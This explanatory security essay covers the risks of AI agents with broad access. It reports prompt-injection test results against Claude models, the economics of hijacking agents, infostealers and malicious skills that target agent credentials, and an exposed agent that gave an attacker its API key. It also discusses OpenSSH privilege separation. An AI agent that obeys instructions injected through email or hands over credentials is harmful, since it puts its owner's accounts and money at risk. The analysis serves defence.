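In a coding test of Opus 5, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.68% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken almost every scenario. According to Anthropic, it broke 27, some of which were easy to exploit repeatedly, and failed all 200 attempts in the other 13. An attacker whose email fails against Alice's agent may therefore gain very little by sending it again.

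An attacker who learns from each failure can have a better chance of success than the formula predicts, because later attempts are stronger. But repeated attempts also give Alice or her mail provider more chances to notice. The real probability could therefore be higher or lower than 94%, and the figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks accumulate.

The average success rate is more informative when one attacker targets many people. If an email reaches a million agents and succeeds against 0.1% of them, about a thousand comply, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The outcomes might be strongly correlated, since users of the same product share its weaknesses. A given email could then fail nearly everywhere or work against a large share of the product's users at once.

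### Better models against better attackers

Models keep getting harder to fool, which is the best argument against worrying too much about these attacks. Attackers succeeded within ten attempts against Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases on the older Gray Swan test, and against Fable 5.1 in 0.7% on the newer one. The drop is probably too large to be explained entirely by differences between the tests. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, seven months after OpenAI acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved.

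Resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 without its other safeguards, which made up the difference. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, lists weaker resistance to prompt injection among the setbacks in Mythos 5.

A more serious problem is that a success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. For the coding test, Gray Swan later built a stronger automated attacker by training it longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in parentheses, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's filter, which checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models used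 extended reasoning.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |

When only the attacker changed, the share of attempts Opus 5 resisted fell from 97% to 9%. The filter then stopped most attempts against the model, but with 200 tries per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

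The figures for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards redirect many of its requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but these may have been easier cases, since the safeguards had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. If an attack succeeds, it makes little difference to Alice which model handled the request.

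Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the evaluation, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up an agent and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to read 90.9% as a forecast, but it is weaker for widely sold agents, because an attacker can buy the same product, connect it to their own mailbox and practice there without alerting anyone. They would still have to guess what is in Alice's mailbox and which instructions she has given her agent.

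Anthropic developed browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models in 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten scenarios and against Opus 5 in seven. With a filter on incoming text and a second check on the agent's actions, none succeeded against either model. Zero successes in 110 scenarios are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3% in similar situations. The attacks also weren't adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who had practiced against them might have done better.

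Stronger models raise the cost of an attack by making it less likely to succeed, and they may make careless mass emails unprofitable. But they don't reduce what an attacker gains from an attempt that works. If that attempt reaches a mailbox, a bank session and a work server together, the gain can cover the cost of hundreds of failures.

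## Why attackers seek out agents with broad access

The case for expecting criminals to look for agents rests on three premises:

1. An agent with broad access concentrates valuable authority in one place.
2. Taking over the agent is cheap compared with attacking each of its owner's accounts.
3. One method works against many installations, because many people run the same software.

If all three hold, attackers who want money will target such agents. After finding hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard similarly argued that an attacker who exploits a flaw in one of them "does not need to break into multiple systems" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens*, 2026).

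An attack is worth trying if its expected gain is positive:

expected gain = chance of success × value − cost

Suppose an attacker emails hidden instructions to many people's agents. In the table, the narrow agent can only read a calendar, while the broad one can use a mailbox, a browser with logged-in sessions and keys to several servers. Value means what the attacker can earn, which is often less than what the owner loses. All the numbers are hypothetical.

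| | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per email | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Value to the attacker | €5 | €2,000 |
| Cost per email | €0.01 | €0.01 |
| Expected gain per email | −€0.005 | €1.99 |
| Expected gain from 100,000 emails, after spending €20,000 to develop the attack | −€20,500 | €179,000 |

The third premise matters because the attacker pays the €20,000 only once. An attack on agents with broad access recovers that cost after about 10,000 emails. If only 1,000 people used the software, the attacker would lose about €18,000.

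An attacker usually can't tell in advance which agents have broad access. If one agent in 20 does, the average value falls to about €105, and the attacker loses about €10,500 on the same 100,000 emails. People who limit their agents' access therefore give some protection to people who don't.

The formula leaves out what else the attacker could do with the same time and money. An attacker may pass up a profitable attack on agents if stealing something else pays better, so the argument holds only if agents also compare well with other targets.

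Attackers can exploit an agent by stealing its credentials and using them elsewhere, or by hijacking the agent and making it act for them. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns stolen credentials.

### From a general sweep to named files

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session cookies, keys and tokens from a computer. In early 2026 there was little sign that the people who write infostealers were interested in agents. *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (Hurley, 2026) reports that IBM counted 300,000 thefts of ChatGPT credentials in 2025, about the same as the year before. Ryan Anschutz of IBM's incident response team saw no indication that infostealers were singling out AI desktop applications.

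That February, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, found one that had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018. It had no module for OpenClaw and copied files with certain extensions and in certain directories. Hudson Rock wrote that the malware "inadvertently struck gold", but it also gave OpenClaw's directory as an example of the names the malware looked for, so the theft may not have been entirely accidental.

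The stolen files included a token that would let a thief connect to the agent from outside if its network port was open. They also included the agent's notes about its owner and a private key for signing messages as the victim's device. A thief could have used the stolen credentials to hijack the agent, though Hudson Rock did not report that anyone did. It predicted that infostealer developers would soon write dedicated modules for agents.

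In May, the AI security company Straiker described a campaign that used fake Claude Code pages to install malware that steals keys for AI tools, along with browser passwords. By September, Gen Digital, which makes antivirus software, had found infostealers configured to collect data from Claude, Cursor, Codex and several other coding agents. It had detected two of these infostealers among tens of thousands of its users over three months, although a detection does not mean the malware succeeded in stealing anything.

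In October, Symantec analysed the Aoki infostealer, whose earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers but ignored AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that the newest version looks for specific files belonging to Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, and also takes tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. The security company Check Point described what appears to be the same malware under the name Aokigahara. Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* reports that Check Point found a module called "aisessions" devoted to AI tools.

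Neither company showed what happened to the stolen credentials. Check Point could not confirm that anyone had resold or reused them, and saw no extortion attempts. Symantec gave no number of victims, as the journalist 一色 points out in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている OpenCodeのキー流出とインフォスティーラー「Aoki」から学ぶ対策*.

SpyCloud, which tracks stolen credentials, has counted more than 130,000 infections with another infostealer, WardenStealer, since August 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *Пароль більше не потрібен*, citing the news site Cyber Press. WardenStealer collects Claude Code tokens and Codex login data, but it also takes browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, so many of the infected computers may have had no agent on them.

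In stolen data from 5,871 computers, the identity company Okta found Anthropic login tokens from 404 (about 7%) and Google tokens from 4,144 (about 71%). If WardenStealer's victims were similar, about 9,000 of them would have had an Anthropic token. However, Okta counted browser cookies, which show that someone used Claude on the web, not that they had installed an agent. Only 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens were still valid when the data appeared on Telegram.

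The shift between February and October shows that malware authors now look for agents' files on purpose. It is weaker evidence that they consider those files especially valuable, because adding a few file names to an existing infostealer takes almost no effort, and even a small expected gain would justify it.

### Malicious skills

A skill is an add-on for the AI agent OpenClaw that contains instructions and can also contain code. The security company Acronis found more than 575 malicious skills posing as utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. The skills installed trojans, infostealers and miners, which use the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency. Code in a skill runs with the permissions the owner has already given the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to obtain any.

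Scanning skills before publication catches only some of the malicious ones. In February, OpenClaw's maintainers announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would scan uploads to ClawHub, the directory where people find skills. The Hacker News reports that attackers were already publishing skills that contained no malware but led users to lookalike OpenClaw websites that hosted it.

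These skills support the third premise, since an attacker can upload one package and reach everyone who installs it. They are weaker evidence for the first. A cryptocurrency miner doesn't need the owner's mailbox, and an infostealer can copy the owner's files without an agent. Some of these criminals may see OpenClaw mainly as a new way to get people to install ordinary malware. Acronis's figure also counts packages, so it could include hundreds of skills that a few attackers published and hardly anyone downloaded.

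### Intruders who use the agent already installed

Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* summarizes two intrusions, described by the security company Elastic in November 2026, in which attackers ran commands through AI applications on the victims' computers. On a Windows computer, an attacker who had connected remotely used Claude Code to prepare tools and reach an outside server through a concealed connection. On a Mac, an attacker used the ChatGPT desktop application to run commands that read a document about the company's internal infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords. The attackers already had access to both computers, so neither case shows a flaw in the AI applications.

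Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, says that when an attacker is behind an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it." The agent's commands run under the employee's user ID, and other things also make the two hard to tell apart:

- The program that launched the commands is one the employee installed, and it usually carries its maker's valid digital signature.
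- Coding agents read files, run commands and contact outside servers all day, so these actions are not suspicious in themselves.
- The agent's requests to online accounts come from the employee's usual computer.

A thief who copies a token and uses it elsewhere is easier to detect, because the requests come from an unfamiliar device and network address. Elastic recommends comparing current activity with what is normal for each user. An agent that has edited code for months and then opens the password store should stand out. But an agent also does new things when its owner asks, so this method may produce many false alarms.

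Malware used the same approach before Elastic's cases. In 2025 Google described QuietVault, a program that steals developers' tokens and then uses AI tools already on the computer to search for more secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. Malicious software packages in the s1ngularity attack did much the same with Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, Techzine reports. This approach lets attackers search with a model that can interpret text and that the victim pays for.

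### Thieves who only want the model

Many thieves want free use of an expensive model, not the owner's email or files. They look for API keys, strings that let a program use a paid service and bill the key's owner. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. A thief can use the key directly or sell access to others. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes discounts of 70% to 90% on normal subscription prices.

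Google saw more buyers and sellers in the trade during 2026, and the average advertised price of an account more than doubled, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. A group that Google calls UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports.

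In October 2026, at least nine platforms that serve AI developers disclosed security incidents. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), by two researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, traces what happened to two corporate keys stolen in one of these break-ins. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested each key with a single request to a model. For several days, a small program made 14 to 120 calls a day to check that the keys still worked. Then the thieves tested which models one of the keys could use and began sending requests in bulk. They made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded before the key stopped working for them.

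METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, described in detail a theft that began with an agent. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a rented server. A Google login was supposed to protect the control page, but a programming error silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key. The attacker also added an SSH key to keep access to the server, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests often use large amounts of computing.

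METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names suggesting AI agents. If so, the attacker was specifically looking for agents, and taking one over required little more than a question, which supports the argument's second premise. But the attacker used only the API key, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. An agent with access to only that key would have been just as valuable to the attacker.

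The attacker probably earned much less than $600,000. At the discounts Okta describes, reselling all the credits would have brought in between $60,000 and $180,000.

### Other targets on the same computer

Wiz also analyzed which secrets infostealers take. Credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, made up 46%, and Google Cloud credentials made up 13%. AI platform credentials, mostly OpenAI API keys, made up about 5%, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026). These shares partly reflect how many people keep AWS keys on their computers, and they don't measure each key's value.

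Other data suggests that many AWS keys are valuable to attackers. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked keys, verified 64,024 AWS keys from public code and other public sources and found that 88% still worked. Of those it examined closely, 84% gave full administrator access, according to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026). A thief with such a key can control a company's servers, storage and databases without compromising an agent.

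This evidence weakens the first premise. Cloud keys concentrate authority just as agents do, and thieves can find more of them. The market for stolen model access also weakens the premise, because an agent's broad access doesn't raise the price of its API key.

The second premise also has a weakness, because it compares taking over an agent with attacking each account separately, but an infostealer copies every credential it can find on a computer at once. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026) describes VOLTA-AUTODOXER, malware that collects cookies, OAuth tokens, SSH keys and cloud keys, and searches the victim's logged-in Gmail account for purchase receipts. It then sends its findings to a language model, which ranks the victim's assets by how easily the thief could turn them into money. This gives an attacker much of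 what an AI assistant could offer, even if Alice has never installed one.

An agent with broad access is therefore most useful to an attacker who has no malware on the victim's computer. An unprotected control page like METR's, or an email to Alice's agent, can then give the attacker access that would otherwise require a separate break-in. The agent is less useful once an infostealer is running under Alice's account, because its credentials are only one of the things the infostealer can steal.

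### What victims are known to have lost

Stolen credentials have caused financial losses, though some figures come only from the victims. A small development team said its bill for Google's Gemini rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours after someone obtained its API key, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*. After the October break-ins, users of the coding agent OpenCode reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars. The $600,000 of usage in METR's case was real, but the model's developer had provided the credits free, so METR did not lose that sum in cash.

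The largest reported theft of money in the October incidents had little to do with models. Read and McCarthy mention an allegation on social media that thieves used keys stored with the hosting company Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Zeabur, another affected platform, is closing because of its break-in.

Losses from hijacked agents are much less well documented. Elastic described what the intruders did on two computers but gave no figure for the damage, and Acronis counted malicious skills but not victims. METR's case began with a hijacked agent, but any money the attacker made came from the key the agent revealed. None of these cases involves what Alice has most reason to fear, an agent that pays a thief or hands over a mailbox because of a stranger's email.

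Such attacks may be rare, since stealing keys is easier and is already profitable. They may also be harder to discover than key theft. The owner of a stolen API key eventually receives a bill or runs out of credit. If Alice's agent pays a false invoice, she may report it as invoice fraud without suspecting the agent.

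## How common Linux malware is and what that implies for agents

In 2023 Elastic, which later described the two intrusions through AI applications, recorded more than nine in ten of its malware detections on Linux. Alice might still expect her agent to be safer on Linux than on Windows, because many people use Linux for years without antivirus software and never notice an infection. Their experience is compatible with Elastic's figure because the Linux computers that criminals are known to infect are mostly servers and small devices, not laptops.

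### Why the counts disagree

Elastic publishes figures on signature detections and behavior alerts, based on data that its customers agree to share. A signature detection means its software found a known pattern of text or bytes in a file or in memory. A behavior alert means a program did something suspicious, such as posing as a system tool. The table gives shares from the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of Elastic's *Global Threat Report*.

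| Count | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detections, 2022 | 54.4% | 39.4% | 6.2% |
| Signature detections, 2023 | 92.1% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Signature detections, 2024 | 32.2% | 66.1% | 1.7% |
| Behavior alerts, 2023 | 2.8% | 94.2% | 3.0% |
| Behavior alerts, 2024 | 3.3% | 92.7% | 4.0% |

The first row is in doubt. When the 2022 report came out, MacTech (2022) gave the figures reversed, with 54.4% on Windows and 39.4% on Linux, and Elastic's own announcement put Linux at nearly 40%. Elastic's current copy of the report puts Linux first, and the 2023 edition uses those figures for its year-on-year comparison. Somebody evidently swapped the two labels, but the documents don't show which version is wrong. The 2023 edition also has a smaller error, giving Linux 91.2% in the text and 92.1% in a chart. Only the chart's figure brings the total to about 100%.

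The figure fell from 92% to 32% a year later, but Elastic had changed how it processed the data and counted only malware families it could name. It said the earlier figure had included "weakly attributable events", so the drop doesn't mean that Linux became safer. In 2025 Elastic again found most attacks on Windows. Linux and macOS had far fewer, in line with their smaller presence in businesses, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers don’t linger, they strike and move on*.

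How Elastic collects its data also explains much of the gap between signatures and behavior alerts. In a summary for security managers, Elastic (2023) attributed the 94% partly to its expanded monitoring of Windows. It added that most of the Linux infections were automated and possibly indiscriminate. Automated attacks reuse the same few programs, which signatures catch easily, and one infected server can trigger many detections. A human intruder on an office network is more likely to set off behavior alerts.

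Other companies' figures have similar limits. Acronis (2026) monitors more than a million computers but focuses its statistics on Windows because it sees more threats there. Malware counts also miss intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use the programs already installed. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the previous year's detections involved no malware.

Alice couldn't work out her own risk from a count of infections, even a perfect one. Suppose a company has 950 Windows laptops, 19 of them infected, and 50 Linux laptops, one of them infected. Windows accounts for 95% of the infections, but a laptop of either kind has a 2% chance of being infected. To compare the risks, she would also need to know how many computers run each system, and the published shares don't include that.

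### Servers, small devices and desktops

Linux runs most servers. *Ransomware* (2024), a study of Linux-based connected devices, cites estimates of its server share between 62.4% and 70.4%. Linux also runs many routers, cameras and other small devices, which often keep a factory-set password and go years without updates. Two old malware families, Gafgyt and Mirai, take over such devices and use them to flood websites with traffic. The two families made up 46% of the Linux trojans in Elastic's 2023 data.

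Academic researchers have also concentrated on these machines. *A Survey on Cross-Architectural IoT Malware Threat Hunting* (2023) credits Cozzi and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of Linux malware. They later traced how malware families for connected devices reuse one another's code, and Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai's spread and its victims over seven months.

Much less is known about desktops, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how common malware is on those running Linux. LinuxSecurity's *Linux Desktop Adoption Surges to 5% with Security Gaps Identified* reports that Linux passed 5% of US desktop computers in June 2025, and that no dataset tracks how many of them attackers have compromised. *Uncovering linux desktop espionage* (Schmidt, Strasda and Schinzel, 2025) analyzes ten malware families that spy on Linux desktop users and describes the subject as largely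 unexamined. Some of this malware is the work of capable attackers.

Alice's laptop avoids most of the attacks that hit servers because it usually sits behind a home router that blocks incoming connections, and it probably doesn't accept remote logins. If she moves her agent to a rented server so that it can work while the laptop is off, she loses that protection.

### What attacks Linux servers

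Many attacks on Linux servers begin with password guessing. Administrators log in through SSH, and a server that accepts SSH passwords from anywhere on the internet receives guesses constantly. Security Magazine reports that 89% of the suspicious behavior on Linux in Elastic's 2024 data involved this kind of guessing.

The South Korean security company AhnLab studies attacks on Linux servers with honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. In its *Q1 2026 Malware Statistics Report for Linux SSH Servers* (2026), P2PInfect accounted for 70.3% of attack sources. P2PInfect is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Because a worm turns its victims into attackers, it has more sources than malware that criminals spread from a few servers. The 70.3% is therefore not the share of infected servers that carry P2PInfect. The other main threats included Mirai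 and the cryptocurrency miner XMRig.

One intruder in the same quarter guessed a password, checked the decoy's network settings, memory and disk space, and installed a tool for relaying internet traffic. AhnLab thinks the intruder wanted to use the server as a proxy to hide where the traffic came from. In the second quarter, according to AhnLab's *Statistical Report on Malware Targeting Linux SSH Servers in Q2 2026* (2026), some intruders installed XMRig under the name of a common database program, "mysql", along with a second program that searched for other SSH servers and tried a list of passwords on them.

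The security company Flare discovered SSHStalker, a network of hijacked servers. After a correct password guess, its malware downloads a compiler and builds its other components on the victim's machine, according to Хакер's *Для управления новым ботнетом SSHStalker используется IRC* (2026). It then tries to become root through 16 flaws in Linux kernels from 2009 and 2010. It also collects AWS keys, and a scheduled task restarts it within a minute if someone stops it.

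Attackers now also break into servers through the software that runs AI models. Malware called PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, most of them running vulnerable versions of open-source AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). It mines cryptocurrency and uses each infected server to find and attack others. The known break-ins exploited ordinary programming errors, so a model's resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them.

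Most of these attackers want computing power, bandwidth or an IP address to hide behind, and they don't care whose server it is. But if the server runs Alice's agent, they also get her tokens.

### Why desktop malware seems rare

People usually give four reasons for the apparent rarity of malware on Linux desktops: users don't work as root, software comes from trusted repositories, systems vary too much for one attack to work everywhere, and there are too few desktops to interest attackers.

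The first reason has some support. In November 2026, attackers began exploiting an OpenSSH flaw that let them log in to certain accounts with any password longer than 256 characters. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (2026) reports that OpenSSH's default settings kept them from logging in directly as root. However, the official cloud images of Alpine Linux, one of the affected systems, include a default user who can become root without a password, so an attacker who logged in as that user could still take over the machine.

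Ordinary accounts also offer less protection when the kernel has a flaw. In spring 2026, attackers exploited Copy Fail, a flaw that let any user become root on all major Linux distributions released since 2017. The exploit was a 732-byte script that worked every time, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026).

Many criminals don't need root, because an ordinary account holds cookies, keys and documents. Elastic saw slightly fewer attempts to gain higher privileges in 2024 and suggested that stolen credentials had made them less necessary. Windows has withheld administrator rights from everyday programs since 2007, yet infostealers are still common there. Working without root limits what malware can do to the machine, but it doesn't explain why Linux would have so little malware.

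The second, stronger reason is that a Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, combines the kernel with thousands of programs that its maintainers have packaged and signed. Alice can install most of what she needs from this repository instead of searching the web for a download, which closes off a common route for malware. *What the 2025 Elastic Global Threat Report reveals* (Kerr, 2025) states that about 61% of the malware samples were trojanized software, meaning malware that poses as something useful.

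Linux package repositories depend mainly on trust in their maintainers rather than on malware scanning. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap and Obermeier-Velazquez, 2024) reports interviews with maintainers of several major distributions, only one of which, Wolfi OS, actively scanned packages for malware. The study also tested six open-source scanners, most of which raised many false alarms and seldom caught real malware. In 2024, an attacker who had spent about two years earning the trust of a project's maintainer put a back door into the compression tool xz. The back door reached test versions of Debian and Fedora before an engineer noticed it.

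Developers also install a lot of software from elsewhere. The npm registry, where anyone can publish JavaScript packages, held 87% of the malicious packages CrowdStrike identified in its latest reporting period, according to Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026). Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026) notes that Quasar Linux, malware found in May 2026, steals developers' cloud, Git and package-registry credentials, which thieves could use to publish malicious packages under a trusted name.

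Differences between Linux systems do stop some attacks. Özgün Kültekin, who discovered the OpenSSH flaw, made about 17,600 unusual login attempts against many different builds of the software. Only builds that used the musl C library and lacked PAM, the standard Linux login system, let in users they should have refused. Most desktop distributions were therefore unaffected. But the Copy Fail flaw was in the kernel that all distributions share, and SSHStalker gets around many differences by compiling itself on the victim's machine.

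### The spread threshold

The fourth reason, that Linux desktops are few, has a mathematical side. Malware that spreads by itself keeps growing only if each infected computer infects more than one other on average. Let *n* be the number of computers that an infected machine tries to infect, *s* the share of them that run the right system, and *p* the chance that an attempt on such a system works. The average number of new infections is then

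R = n × s × p

If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If *N* machines are infected at the start, the expected total is N + NR + NR² + …, which equals N / (1 − R).

Suppose malware emails itself to 100 people, and 2% of those who use the operating system it targets run it. The table compares this with a worm that guesses SSH passwords. The percentages of users on Windows and Linux are close to the real ones, and the other numbers are invented.

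| Malware | Attempts (n) | Right system (s) | Success (p) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, by email | 100 | 70% | 2% | 1.4 |
| Linux, by email | 100 | 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Linux, by email among developers | 100 | 60% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Linux SSH worm | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 |

The Linux and Windows malware are equally good at fooling their victims. If each email outbreak starts with 1,000 infected machines, the Linux malware reaches about 1,111 in total and stops. The Windows malware infects about 28,900 new machines in its tenth round alone, and continues until it runs short of vulnerable machines or people start removing it.

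The third row shows why a small overall share gives uneven protection. If Linux users mostly write to each other, malware can spread among them even though few other people use Linux. The SSH worm succeeds in only one of every 200,000 attempts, but it can easily make a million attempts before an infected server is cleaned. If administrators cleaned infected servers ten times faster, the worm would have time for about 100,000 attempts, R would fall to 0.5, and the outbreak would shrink.

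The threshold applies only to malware that spreads by itself. Criminals can keep distributing an infostealer through fake download pages as long as it is profitable, even if no victim infects anyone else. They will write a Linux version if the extra victims are worth more than the extra work. That work is probably getting easier, since Kerr reports a rise in simple malware that Elastic thinks attackers produced with help from language models.

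### Which reasons still hold for an agent

Suppose Alice gives her agent passwordless sudo, lets it install third-party skills and has it read her email. Working from an ordinary account no longer protects her system, because any command an attacker gets the agent to run can run as root.

The Debian repository protects Alice only if her agent uses it, and third-party skills come from elsewhere. She could tell the agent to install only Debian packages, but an agent with sudo could still add another source if an attacker persuaded it to.

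The small number of Linux desktops still helps protect their users from conventional malware. Acronis found malicious OpenClaw skills that delivered malware to Windows and macOS, so a Linux user who installed one may have avoided most of the harm. But attackers who inject instructions into an email don't need a separate version for Linux. An instruction to forward last month's messages can work on any operating system, so everyone who uses that agent is a potential victim.

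Variety among Linux systems helps even less, because the agent can adapt the attack to each one. An attacker who doesn't know where Alice's distribution keeps a file can tell the agent to find it. If the first command fails, the agent can read the error message and try another. Differences between models may matter more, since an attack that works on one often fails on another.

The spread threshold applies to agents too. Suppose a hijacked agent sends the attacker's instructions to Alice's 500 contacts, 40 of whom have agents that read their mail. The attack grows if more than one in 40 of those agents, or 2.5%, obeys and passes the message on, whatever operating systems the contacts use. In the tests described earlier, single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the threshold lies between the two rates. Those tests didn't require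 the agent to send others a working copy of the attack, which is probably harder. A mail provider could also block the message once it recognized it. But if 400 of Alice's contacts had such agents, the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

Low malware counts mostly reflect which targets attackers have chosen so far and which computers security companies watch. Elastic makes a similar point about macOS, which had the fewest detections in 2024, and declines to conclude that macOS is more secure or less likely to be a target. The attack Alice should worry about most is her agent forwarding her mailbox to a stranger. That may involve no malicious file for a scanner to find, so detections could stay at zero even if such attacks became common.

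Linux can still be a good choice for running an agent, because its permission system works whether or not malware is rare. If Alice runs the agent under a separate account without sudo and closes her home directory to other users, a hijacked agent can't read her cookies or SSH keys. Linux's isolation tools can further restrict the agent's access to files and the network. According to LinuxSecurity, businesses often enforce such controls on their servers, but the same protections mostly go unused on personal computers.

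These controls also depend on a secure kernel. On a computer without the fix for Copy Fail, a hijacked agent able to run a short script could have become root from its separate account, so Alice has to install updates promptly. No setting on her laptop limits what the agent can do with its Gmail token.

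## Privilege separation in programs and in agents

A separate Linux account can keep Alice's agent out of her files. But the agent needs some authority to be useful, and the program that holds this authority also reads strangers' email. Privilege separation gives those two jobs to different programs. OpenSSH's developers split their remote-login server this way. The server accepts data from anyone on the internet and needs root to check passwords, open terminals and start processes under the right user ID. When a single process did all of this, a bug in the code that handled network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

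### One login, step by step

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the server. Each connection gets two processes. An unprivileged process handles everything that arrives from the network. A second process, the monitor, keeps root and acts only on requests from the unprivileged one. When Alice logs in with a password, the following happens:

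1. Alice's laptop connects. The server starts a monitor for this connection, and the monitor starts the unprivileged process. That process makes an empty directory its entire file system and switches to a user ID that nothing else uses.
2. The laptop and the server agree on encryption keys. To prove its identity, the server has to sign a hash (a short fingerprint of the exchange) with its private key. The unprivileged process sends the hash to the monitor and gets back a signature, but never receives the key.
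3. The laptop sends Alice's username. The unprivileged process can't read the list of accounts, so it passes the name to the monitor, which replies whether that user may log in.
4. The laptop sends the password. The unprivileged process passes it on, and the monitor checks it.
5. If the password is right, the unprivileged process packs up the state of the connection, including the encryption keys and any waiting data, and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which switches to Alice's user ID and unpacks that state. The old process couldn't make the switch itself because that requires root.
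6. The new process has Alice's authority and no more. When she needs a terminal, which only root can set up, the monitor opens one and passes it over as an open file.

The monitor accepts only requests from a fixed table, and the valid entries change as the login proceeds. At first the unprivileged process may request only one signature and the numbers it needs to set up encryption. It may then look up a username, and only after that submit a password or key. Any other request makes the monitor shut down, which ends the connection.

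An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process therefore can't skip the password check. Even if that process acts as though the login succeeded, the server grants access only if the monitor has also approved the login, according to JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*. Newer versions of OpenSSH also run the unprivileged process in an operating-system sandbox.

### What the split contained and what it missed

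After the split, 17,589 lines of code ran without special privileges and 8,391 lines (32.3%) still ran with them. These figures include encryption and compression libraries that OpenSSH uses. In OpenSSH's own code, a quarter of the lines ran with special privileges. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, added about 3,000, and measured no significant slowdown.

By one estimate, privilege separation in one program would stop two thirds of new programming errors from giving an attacker extra privileges, assuming errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. The benefit may be larger, because the code that first handles strangers' data is the easiest to attack, and the separation took away its privileges.

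They also checked the design against five known flaws, each of which had allowed an attacker to become root. Three required no login: one in the code that checked incoming packets, one in the zlib compression library and one in a login method called challenge-response. With the split, an attacker who exploited any of these would have controlled only the unprivileged process. The other two required a valid account, and the attacker would have gained no authority beyond that account's. Some of the five were found after the split was in place, which is stronger evidence for the design than if all five had been known beforehand.

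The split can't contain an error in the part that keeps root. *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from the security company Qualys, describes such an error. If a client didn't log in within two minutes, a timer interrupted the privileged process and ran code that wasn't safe to run at that moment. Qualys' researchers timed their messages to exploit this and became root on a 32-bit Debian system without logging in, after six to eight hours on average. The split probably couldn't have contained the password flaw of November 2026 either, because the monitor checks passwords.

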